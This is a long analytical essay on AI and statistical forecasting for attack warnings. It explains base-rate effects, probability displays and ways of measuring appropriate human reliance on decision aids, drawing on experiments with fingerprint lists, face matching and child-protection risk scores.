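A forecasting tool built on a language model doesn't need a library of patterns or an equation for each kind of event. The company Cassi AI built the leading system on ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything outdated or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

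Simpler versions consist of one model, a news summary and a page of instructions. The forecasting website Metaculus tells its models to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer before they give a percentage. It also tells them to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice on average, but warning analysts are mostly concerned with cases where the status quo does not hold.

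In 2026 these systems became about as accurate as expert human forecasters on public questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable each month. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

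Metaculus compares bots and professional forecasters on the same questions at the same time. Its score for a team of the ten best bots against ten professionals is zero when the teams do equally well and negative when the professionals are ahead. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer season. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Professionals still took the top four individual places that summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't match the best human forecasters.

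These contests use questions with clear answers and plenty of public information, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. They are a good reason to consult an AI forecaster about an election or a treaty. They are weaker evidence that it could predict a surprise attack, because the relevant facts are secret, the enemy may be planting false ones, and someone has to think of the question first.

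### What a warning is worth when attacks are rare

Suppose a program watches 100 districts for ten weeks, which makes 1,000 district-weeks, and there are attacks in 20 of them. The program flags 70% of the attacks. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the district-weeks without one. This sounds like a good program, and an analyst who sees a warning might think an attack is about 70% likely. The counts are:

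| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 14 | 49 | 63 |
| No warning | 6 | 931 | 937 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 63 warnings (22%) come before an attack. Quiet weeks are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more false warnings than there are correct ones.

The warning is still useful because it raises the probability of an attack in that district from 2% to about 22%. When the program gives no warning, the probability is about 0.6%. The sensible response to a warning is to examine the district more closely and take inexpensive precautions, such as sending a patrol or moving a vulnerable convoy, without reporting that an attack is coming. If a precaution would reliably prevent the damage, it is worth taking whenever it costs less than about 22% of that damage. The probability rises to about 53% if another report then comes in that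 the program hasn't already counted and that is four times as likely before an attack as otherwise.

The 22% figure applies only to this region and period, so an analyst who moves to a new posting can't rely on it there. In a calmer region with 2 attacks per 1,000 district-weeks, less than 3% of the same program's warnings would be right. With 200 attacks per 1,000 district-weeks, 78% would be right.

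A high accuracy figure can hide missed events and false warnings. The program in the example is right in 945 of 1,000 cases, so its maker could truthfully advertise 94.5% accuracy, but a program that never issued a warning would be right in 98% of cases. The civil-war model was right in 97% of cases even though it missed 38 of 40 conflicts at the 50% threshold. Lockheed Martin's figure of more than 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many crises the tool caught and how many of its warnings were false.

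*Raven Sentry* (2024), an article by US Army colonel Thomas Spahr in the military journal *Parameters*, describes an AI tool with which US intelligence staff in Afghanistan tried to predict insurgent attacks. By October 2020 the tool had reached 70% accuracy, meaning that attacks followed about 70% of the warnings it rated most probable. By this definition, the figure should be compared with the 22% in the example, not with the 70% of attacks flagged, and it is impressive by that comparison. But it doesn't measure what share of attacks came without such a warning. The tool's value also depends on how often the places it flagged were attacked anyway.

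Users differ in how many false alarms they will accept. Muthiah and colleagues found that some analysts wanted EMBERS to issue many alerts, which they would sift themselves. Others treated it as a source of data on one country and wanted only alerts that were likely to be right. The developers therefore let analysts set the threshold for alerts. This also makes analysts partly responsible for what the system leaves out.

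### Putting a prediction on the screen

Words for probability are easy to misread. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that his colleagues had agreed to call an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked what odds they had in mind, the answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. The US directive on analytic standards now assigns each term a range of probabilities, but this doesn't help much with rare events. A 22% chance counts as "unlikely" even when it is 11 times the usual risk, so a commander who reads that an attack is unlikely may not realise how much the risk has risen.

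A number avoids this, provided that the program's past forecasts support it. The normal rate should appear beside it, for example "22% this week, against a usual 2%". A number can also look more exact than it is. The example rests on only 14 attacks that the program caught, so showing "22.2%" would overstate its precision.

A probability also needs a period. If the chance of an attack on a district is 2% every week and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

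$$1 - 0.98^{52} \approx 65\%.$$

The labels "Attack: 2%" and "Attack: 65%" could therefore both describe the same quiet district. The display should also show whether a date is the expected day of an attack or the end of a window, because staff who prepare for an attack on Tuesday may relax on Wednesday.

A short EMBERS alert can contain several faults. Muthiah and colleagues print one that forecasts a violent protest by business people in Caracas on 18 February 2014. It names the main figures, gives likely reasons and cites a news article from the day before, all of which an analyst can check. It also gives a statistical test of whether that week of the year is unusual, to 14 decimal places, but it doesn't give the probability of the protest. It lists three past deaths and a march still to come under one heading, and it dates one of President Maduro's accusations to December 2014, ten months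 after the alert.

Predicted events most need to look different from observed ones on a map, where a tank symbol looks like an observed tank. RAID drew the enemy's predicted moves as red lines and the friendly moves it recommended as blue lines, and could animate both over the next half hour. Commanders said the detail helped them with timing, but a smooth animation of one possible future can make it seem certain. A display can counter this by drawing unobserved events in a different style and by removing a predicted event if its time passes without a report.

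Showing more than one possible future also helps. RAID could present the enemy's most likely course of action and the most dangerous one, each with its likelihood. The two often require different preparations, and a list sorted only by probability may put the most dangerous one near the bottom.

Planners seem to value this kind of exploration more than a single forecast. *An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (Kott, Hansberger and colleagues, 2015) describes an exercise in which 25 military and civilian staff planned an international intervention using models of a country's politics, economy and society. Experts disagreed about the causes of the conflict, so the team modelled both accounts and tried the plan in each. Participants rated the models much higher for exploring and explaining than for predicting, which received a neutral rating on average.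 Their trust was also near the middle of the scale. These ratings don't measure how accurate the forecasts were. Still, exploration seems a reasonable use for a model whose forecasts have no track record. A planner can learn from the model that cutting aid might strengthen a militia, and then look for evidence, without believing a forecast that it will happen in a particular month.

### Scoring a warning that someone acted on

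In the example with 63 warnings, suppose the commander reinforces every flagged district, and the enemy sees this and calls off seven of the 14 attacks that the program flagged. Only 7 of the 63 warnings now come before an attack, so the share of correct warnings falls from 22% to 11%. The share of attacks that the program flagged also falls, from 14 of 20 to 7 of 13. The program looks worse on both measures even though its warnings helped prevent seven attacks. If engineers then retrain it on these records, it may learn that the signs before the cancelled attacks were harmless.

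Reinforcements may also alarm the enemy into attacking, and the warning then looks correct although it helped to cause the attack. Muthiah and colleagues note a similar problem with protest forecasts. If a government responds to a grievance in time, the organisers may cancel the protest, and the alert would then count as a false alarm.

The commander needs two conditional forecasts, one of the chance of an attack if the troops stay where they are and one of the chance if they move. Only one of these conditions will occur, so nobody can check both forecasts. AI forecasters are also less proven on conditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best human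 forecasters on conditional questions.

Games partly avoid this problem because players can restart them. In the RAID experiments, each battle was played twice from the same position, and the institute is using a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. In real operations, staff can record each forecast before anyone acts on it, then record the commander's response. They can then look for evidence that doesn't depend on whether the predicted attack took place, such as captured orders or weapons hidden near the district. If a warning led to reinforcements and no attack followed, staff would leave it unscored until such evidence turned up, rather than count it as a false alarm.

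## What is appropriate reliance, and how is it measured?

Even a well-calibrated program helps only if analysts rely on it appropriately, following its correct outputs and overruling its incorrect ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature does not define appropriate reliance well. Researchers have measured it in several ways, and scores on some popular measures can improve while analysts make more mistakes.

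### Agreement and trust

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final judgement matches the system's output. The switch rate is the share in which people change their first answer after seeing the output. Neither rate accounts for whether the output was right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight used the agreement rate and eight used the switch rate.

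Suppose a program answers the question "attack or no attack?" 100 times and is right 80 times. Its developers then redesign the screen:

| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 64 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement rate | 72% | 82% |
| Wrong final judgements | 24 | 30 |

A developer who tracked only agreement would call the new screen a success. Analysts might also report more trust in it, perhaps because it looks clearer, so a developer who used a questionnaire could reach the same wrong conclusion.

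Trust scores are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they accounted for about 18% of the variation in how readily people agreed with an AI's advice. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report lower trust, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A low score may therefore come from users who are checking the output. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, cite an experiment in which feedback on a system's performance raised people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not match it. They conclude that designers should calibrate people's behaviour, which designers can observe, rather than their trust.

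Measuring agreement separately for right and wrong outputs, as in the table, is much better, as long as the two figures are not then combined into one score. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance. People followed right advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%) but overrode wrong advice about as often as before (37.7%, against 40.0%). The paper cautions that the higher score does not show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

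### Counting the changes of mind

An analyst may agree with a right output because it was persuasive, or because they had already reached the same answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by asking for two judgements. The person answers alone, sees the system's output and then answers again. Only cases in which the first answer and the output differ count towards the two ratios:

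- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to right advice after a wrong first answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep a right first answer against wrong advice.

Suppose an analyst makes 100 assessments of whether an attack is coming and disagrees with the program in 45 of them:

| First answer | Program's output | Cases | Analyst switched | Analyst kept first answer |
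|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 | 6 |

Relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 70%, and relative self-reliance is 6/15, or 40%. By following the program, the analyst corrected 21 errors and made 9 new ones, for a net gain of 12 correct answers.

Whether 12 is a good result depends on the other 55 assessments. Suppose the analyst and the program were both right in 45 of them and both wrong in 10, and the analyst stuck to the shared answer each time. The analyst would then have been right 60 times alone and 72 times with the program. But the program was right 75 times, so the analyst would have done better by accepting every output. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone, so this analyst's reliance would not qualify.

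Researchers need both ratios because an analyst can easily score well on one. An analyst who always switches gets 100% for relative AI reliance and 0% for relative self-reliance, and one who never switches gets the reverse. Someone who switched at random in 70% of disagreements would average 70% and 30%. The analyst in the example, with 70% and 40%, is therefore only slightly better than chance at choosing which outputs to follow.

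*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows that the ratios can move in opposite directions. Explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed out important features. They also led to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation, which a study measuring only relative AI reliance would have missed.

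The same ratios can also produce a very different result when the mix of disagreements changes. If the program had been right in 10 of the 45 disagreements and the analyst in the other 35, ratios of 70% and 40% would mean 7 errors corrected and 21 introduced, a net loss of 14. The mix in an experiment can differ from the mix in ordinary use. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a classifier that was 86% accurate, but chose the reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time. This gave them enough wrong advice to measure relative self-reliance, but the accuracy people reached in the experiment doesn't predict what they would achieve with the classifier in ordinary use.

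Neither ratio includes the 10 cases in which the analyst and the program were both wrong. Such errors could be the most dangerous ones if both rely on the same mistaken assumption about an enemy.

Ranked assessments add a difficulty because an analyst choosing among four courses of action can switch from one wrong answer to another. The analyst may also change a probability without changing the order of the list, in which case researchers can measure how far the analyst's figure moves towards the program's. For example, an analyst who starts at 30%, sees 75% and settles on 48% has moved 40% of the way. Like the switch rate, this measures the program's influence, not whether the analyst was right to accept that influence.

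### What an ideal pair could achieve

A review, *Explain To Decide* (2023), passes on a warning against measuring reliance without a benchmark for the best possible reliance. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, provides one. It treats each judge, human or machine, as turning the evidence on a case into a single number, which tends to be higher when an attack is coming. The numbers for attack cases and quiet cases overlap, so every judge makes some errors. A judge's sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from the hit rate $H$ (the share of attacks the judge reports) and the false alarm rate $F$ (the share of quiet cases the judge reports as attacks):

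$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A judge who guesses has a $d'$ of zero. Sorkin's (2002) report for the US Air Force, *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, equates a $d'$ of 1 with about 69% correct answers and a $d'$ of 2 with about 84%. These figures assume that both answers are equally likely and the judge favours neither.

If two judges make independent errors, the best possible pair has a sensitivity of

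$$d'_{\text{pair}} = \sqrt{d_1'^2 + d_2'^2}.$$

To reach it, the pair weights each judge's number by that judge's sensitivity and adds the results. If the analyst has a sensitivity of 1 and the aid has a sensitivity of 2, the average sums for attack and quiet cases are $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ apart. Because independent errors partly cancel out, the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt{5}$. Dividing the difference in averages by this standard deviation gives a joint sensitivity of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. So even an analyst who is much weaker than the aid can raise accuracy from the aid's 84% to about 87%. The weights needn't be exact, since weighting both judges equally still yields about 86%.

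The pair needs to know how strong each judge's evidence is, and a bare "attack" or "no attack" leaves this out. It also needs the errors to be independent, which is unlikely if the analyst and the program read the same reports. Sorkin gives a general formula for correlated judges. For two of them it reduces to

$$d'_{\text{pair}} = \sqrt{\frac{d_1'^2 + d_2'^2 - 2\rho\, d_1' d_2'}{1-\rho^2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.25, the pair in the example drops from 2.24 to 2.07. With a correlation of 0.5 it drops to 2.00, which is what the aid achieves alone, so the analyst no longer adds anything. An analyst who has spoken to the patrol may therefore contribute more than a more skilful colleague who rereads the reports that the program has already used.

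People may not discount shared evidence enough. In Sorkin's experiments, participants gave slightly too much weight to sources whose members were individually more accurate and agreed more with one another, even when those sources contained no more information overall.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people come to the ideal. In three experiments, just over 100 people judged whether pictures of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. An aid gave its answer first. The experimenters told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they were free to disagree with it. Participants got feedback after every picture.

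People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have scored 93% by copying it every time, and an ideal combination of the two would have scored more than 96%. The aid raised people's sensitivity by 0.54, which left it 1.00 below the ideal combination and 0.29 below whichever was better alone, the person or the aid. In two of the experiments the aid also rated the strength of its evidence, which should have shown people when to defer to it, but they did no better with the ratings than without them.

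Bartlett and McCarley think the most likely explanation is that people moved towards the aid's answer, but not far enough. This is under-reliance, and it occurred even though people knew how accurate the aid was. Judging dots is very different from assessing intelligence reports, but *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) report similar shortfalls.

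People can combine judgements well in some conditions. Sorkin measures a team's efficiency as the squared ratio of its sensitivity to the ideal sensitivity. Some of his human teams reached 0.8 or more, whereas Bartlett and McCarley's participants reached roughly 0.5.

### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places?

In the example with 45 disagreements, the analyst wrongly accepted the program's answer nine times and wrongly rejected it nine times, so it isn't obvious whether the analyst should follow the program more or less often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by defining the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. Here the analyst went with the program in 30 of the 45 disagreements, and the program was also right in 30. The analyst therefore followed the program as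 often as it was right, and the errors came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

Guo and colleagues measure this in terms of payoff, which here can be one point for each right answer. They compare four scores:

| Score | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always following the better of the two judges | 75 |
| Benchmark | Choosing between them as well as the information allows | 90 at most |
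| Benchmark at the same reliance level | Following the program equally often, but in the best cases | 90 at most |
| Actual | What the analyst achieved | 72 |

The *reliance loss* is the score lost by following the program too often or too seldom. It equals the gap between the benchmark and the benchmark at the same reliance level, which is zero here. The *discrimination loss* is the score lost by following the program in the wrong cases. It equals the gap between the benchmark at the same reliance level and the actual score, which is 18 points here. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline so that they can compare experiments.

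An analyst who accepted all 45 outputs would score 75 points, with a reliance loss of 15 and no discrimination loss, and should follow the program less often. The analyst in the example would not benefit from trusting the program more or less overall, and needs help recognising which outputs are wrong.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to be more sceptical probably would not have helped much. In another experiment,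 on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing by consulting their own judgement. That experiment can therefore hardly show whether people and AI work well together.

The method's weak point is its benchmark. A score of 90 is achievable only if the analyst can recognise every one of the program's errors from the information available, which is rarely true. When every case is different, Guo and colleagues can only estimate a range for the benchmark. They calculate the upper end by treating each outcome as knowable in advance, and the lower end by grouping similar cases. Warning work has few similar cases to group, so the range could be wide.

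### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The example so far treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that the 21 errors the analyst corrected were all false alarms, the 9 new errors were all missed attacks, and a missed attack does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the program prevented 21 units and added 180, a net increase of 159, even though the analyst got 12 more answers right. With these errors, the program does more harm than good whenever a missed attack is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm.

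Costs also change when an analyst should overrule the program. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology paper, gives the ideal cutoff for errors of equal cost. With unequal costs, an analyst should report an attack if their own evidence is more than $\beta$ times as likely before an attack as otherwise, where

$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

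and $p$ is the probability of an attack given the program's output. For the warning program in the earlier example of 1,000 district-weeks, $p$ was about 22% after a warning and 0.6% without one. The cutoffs are:

| Program's output | Equal costs | A miss costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 3.5 | 0.18 |
| No warning | 155 | 7.8 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the analyst shouldn't report an attack on a warning alone, because most warnings are false. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the analyst should forward every warning unless their own evidence points against an attack by nearly 6 to 1. A report that is 12 times as likely before an attack as otherwise would then be enough to overrule the program when it gives no warning, but it would fall far short if the two errors were equally bad.

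The right level of reliance can therefore be high for a program's warnings and much lower for its all-clears. Researchers who report one ratio for both will overlook this difference. The commander also has to decide how to weigh misses against false alarms, since neither the analyst nor the software can work this out from the reports. That decision should take into account the less visible effects of false alarms, such as tired troops and staff who have stopped paying attention.

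### When nobody knows the right answer

All these measures require knowing the right answer, which intelligence analysts often learn late or never. An enemy's intentions may stay secret for decades, and acting on a warning can prevent the predicted attack, as with the reinforced districts.

The correct answers that do become known can give a distorted picture of reliance. Suppose a program flags buildings that may contain weapons, and troops search only the ones that an analyst confirms. If the analyst wrongly accepts an output, the search finds nothing and the error is recorded, but if the analyst wrongly rejects one, nobody searches the building and the error may never be discovered. The records would then show plenty of over-reliance and almost no under-reliance, whatever the analysts' real habits were.

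Small samples are also a problem. If a program is right 90% of the time, an analyst is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the analyst's first answer will be right and the program's output wrong in only 8% of assessments. Collecting 15 such cases would take about 190 assessments with known outcomes. Even then, a measured relative self-reliance of 40% would be compatible with a true figure from about 20% to 65%.

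Agencies can measure reliance in exercises where the organisers know the answer, but analysts may be more alert in an exercise than on an ordinary night shift. They can also use old cases with known outcomes, though experienced analysts may remember them. Staff can insert test cases into the daily flow of reports, but someone might mistake one for real intelligence. Agencies can also record each analyst's first judgement, the program's output and the final judgement, then calculate the ratios if the truth emerges later. This requires analysts to record a judgement before they see the ranking, which many tools do not ask them to do.

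Most researchers avoid the problem by choosing tasks with known answers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. In half of the experiments, the researchers acknowledged limitations in their choice of participants or tasks. A panel of senior analysts could judge more realistic cases, but if the panel, the analyst and the program all rely on the same mistaken assumption about the enemy, the panel will mark a wrong answer as correct.

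## How does a ranked list change an analyst's judgement?

Researchers who know the right answer can put a wrong one at the top of a list and count how many people choose it. They can also change only how the evidence is presented, for example by removing the ranking or showing a single answer. Most of these experiments use aircraft, fingerprints or faces, and some participants do this work for a living.

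### Information or a recommendation?

In 1990 William Crocoll and Bruce Coury compared two kinds of computer advice in an air-defence task where people had to identify aircraft and respond to them. Status information gave the computer's judgement of whether an aircraft was friendly, hostile or unknown. A recommendation proposed what to do about the aircraft without identifying it. Both kinds helped when they were right, but wrong advice hurt performance more when people had only a recommendation than when they had only status information.

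A likely reason is that status information leaves the person some work to do. Someone who reads "hostile" still has to decide what to do, and may notice while deciding that the aircraft is following a civilian route. A ranked list of enemy intentions is also status information by this division, but it leaves the analyst less to do than "hostile" left the air-defence operator.

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested ranked lists directly in 2007. Their 18 participants worked under time pressure in a simulated command post. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. A program helped in one of four ways:

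| Display | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Information only | The possible pairings of units and facts about them, unranked |
| Full ranking | Every pairing, from best to worst |
| Short list | The three best pairings |
| Single answer | The best pairing |

The program was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. Participants decided faster with the program than without it when it was right, but their accuracy fell when it was wrong. In the 80% condition, accuracy fell further with any of the three ranked displays than with the unranked information. In the 60% condition, wrong outputs lowered accuracy with the unranked information too.

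The full ranking showed every option, yet a wrong top entry still did more harm than an error in the unranked information. This difference appeared with the more reliable program, probably because people check a program less when it is usually right. Halving a program's errors may therefore make the remaining ones harder to catch. However, the experiment was small, and it ranked actions rather than explanations.

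A ranking can still improve an analyst's overall accuracy even if it misleads them when the program is wrong. Suppose it raises their accuracy from 85% to 95% when the program is right, and lowers it from 60% to 40% when the program is wrong. The gain is half the size of the loss, so the ranking improves overall accuracy if the program is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the program is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but if it is right 60% of the time, overall accuracy falls from 75% to 73%. These figures count all errors equally, so a ranking that improves accuracy could still do more harm than good if the extra errors it causes are missed attacks.

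The form of the output can also change people's confidence without changing their accuracy. In *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a system that was always right. Only 10% of the pairs showed different people. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw the system's similarity score or only its verdict, and none were as accurate as the system itself. With only the verdict, however, they leaned more towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

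### Moving the right answer down the list

Fingerprint examiners work with ranked lists every day. A computer compares a print from a crime scene with a large database and lists the most similar prints, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches. When the database contains a match, it is usually at the top of the list.

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 prints, making 55,200 comparisons in all. An earlier report on the project, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), explains that only some lists contained the matching print. In those lists, the researchers put the match first, last or close to one end.

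A print's position in the list affected the examiners' decisions, especially when they spent little time on a comparison. Wrong identifications came more often from the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. The computer's similarity scores for the matching prints had no effect. The examiners were trained and doing their usual job, so inexperience can't explain the result.

An examiner could produce this pattern without favouring the top print at all. Suppose an examiner works down the list, stops at the first print that looks good enough, and has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting any print that doesn't match. If the match is first, there is nothing ahead of it to accept by mistake. If it is fifteenth, the chance of stopping too early is

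$$1 - 0.98^{14} \approx 25\%.$$

The examiner applies the same standard to every print, but the order determines which prints are considered properly. To remove this effect, the examiner would have to compare all 15 prints before deciding, which takes longer.

Examiners may also look harder for a match at the top of the list. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that the examiners in the fingerprint study spent more time on whichever print was at the top. The extra time could make an examiner more careful, but it also gives an examiner who expects a match more chances to find small similarities.

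A third possibility is that examiners demand less evidence for the top print, which Bayes' rule justifies up to a point. Suppose half of all 15-print lists contain a match, and the match is at the top in 80% of those. Before the examiner looks, the top print has a 40% chance of being the match, and each of the other 14 has about a 0.7% chance. To become 99% sure that the top print is the match, the examiner needs evidence about 150 times as likely from a match as from a non-match. For any other print, the evidence has to be nearly 14,000 times as likely.

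This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, the computer put the print at the top because its ridges resemble those in the crime-scene print, and the examiner then looks at much the same ridges. An examiner who requires less evidence for a match because of the rank, and is also impressed by the resemblance, counts some of the evidence twice. Second, the reasoning is risky when the culprit isn't in the database, because the top print is then the most similar one among strangers' prints, and in a very large database it may be very similar.

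The experiment may overstate how much list order harms ordinary casework. Because the researchers moved the match, its position was much less informative than usual, and relying on it, which normally helps examiners, led to errors. The experiment still shows that examiners use the position, so a court or a colleague shouldn't treat their conclusion as independent of the computer's.

The same mechanisms probably affect an analyst who reads a list with "attack" at the top. The analyst may open the report about the emptied barracks, see that it fits an attack, and not check the other explanations. In the earlier border example, that report was 90% likely before an attack, but it was also 60% likely during an exercise. Unlike a fingerprint, which can match only one finger, a report can fit several explanations, so an analyst who starts with the top-ranked explanation will nearly always find some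 support for it.

### A mixed result from 2025

Stewart and Kukucka tried something similar with faces. They showed 149 members of the public, recruited online, a surveillance photograph of a robber and three possible matches that a face-recognition program had supposedly found. All three matches were presumably innocent people. The researchers randomly assigned each one a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84.

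| Score shown | Average similarity rating, out of 7 | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores changed how similar people thought the faces were, but not whom they picked. Of the 149 participants, 110 identified one of the three men as the robber, and their choices were split almost evenly among the three. Stewart and Kukucka conclude that automation bias impeded the task, but their data support this only for people's impressions of similarity.

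The candidate with the score of 98 always came first, so the experiment didn't separate the effects of score and position. Together they made no difference to the choice. This conflicts only in part with the fingerprint result, because with three faces on one page nobody has to search far, and stopping early can't do much harm. Many participants also paid little attention, which would tend to hide an effect. Only 21 of them made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen.

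In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with random facts about each man. The man said to have committed similar crimes received 51% of the identifications, compared with 26% for the man said to have been in prison at the time of the robbery and 23% for the man said to have served in the military. Facts about a person may therefore influence a choice more than scores do. But the two tasks used different faces, and the men were white in one and black in the other, so the comparison is uncertain.

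### When software chooses the alternatives

A list can make a judgement harder even if its order has no effect, because the software also selects the wrong answers that the person has to reject. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) studied this at the Australian Passport Office. Staff there check whether each passport applicant's face already appears in the database under another name, and the software shows them the eight most similar faces from the database.

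The researchers recreated this task with real passport photographs. Half of the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant. The faces appeared in random order, so the experiment tested people's ability to choose from such a list, not the effect of rank. Participants had 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
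| Passport officers who review faces among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Half of the lists contained no match, so anyone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. That is slightly better than the passport officers' score, but this strategy would have missed every fraudster.

People were right about 70% of the time in an earlier experiment with ten faces per list, where researchers had chosen the wrong faces by hand from a much smaller collection. White and colleagues attribute part of the difference to ageing, since the photographs in their study were often taken years apart. But people also did badly on lists without a match, where ageing doesn't matter, probably because a search of more than a million faces turns up strangers who look remarkably like the applicant. A larger database improves the chance of finding the right person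 but also produces more convincing wrong candidates.

A language model that suggests explanations for a set of reports could create a similar problem. Its wrong hypotheses will tend to fit the reports well, because it wrote them to fit. An analyst may find eight polished hypotheses from a model harder to reject than three rough ones from a colleague.

Matches are rarer in real passport work than in the test. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent, so nearly all real lists contain no match. They also cite laboratory work in which people were more likely to miss mismatches when these were rare. Warning analysts face the same difficulty because attacks are rare.

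### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

A case from child protection shows that people in a hurry do not always accept what the computer displays, although the experiments might suggest that they do. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. Since August 2016 a program has given most of these reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's dealings with public services. It labels the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home as mandatory investigations, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating.

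The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the program had displayed scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction.

The workers did use the program. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They didn't follow the scores blindly, though:

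| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory only because of the fault | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 displayed, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 displayed, other cases | About 30% |

Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than ones that were too high. When the program underestimated the risk, they were about twice as likely to investigate as in other cases with a similar score. Even when the displayed score for a child's removal was more than 12 points too low, they investigated high-risk cases as often as when the label was correct. However, they also investigated 57% of the cases that the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory, only nine percentage points below the rate for all mandatory cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected inflated scores below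 the top of the scale.

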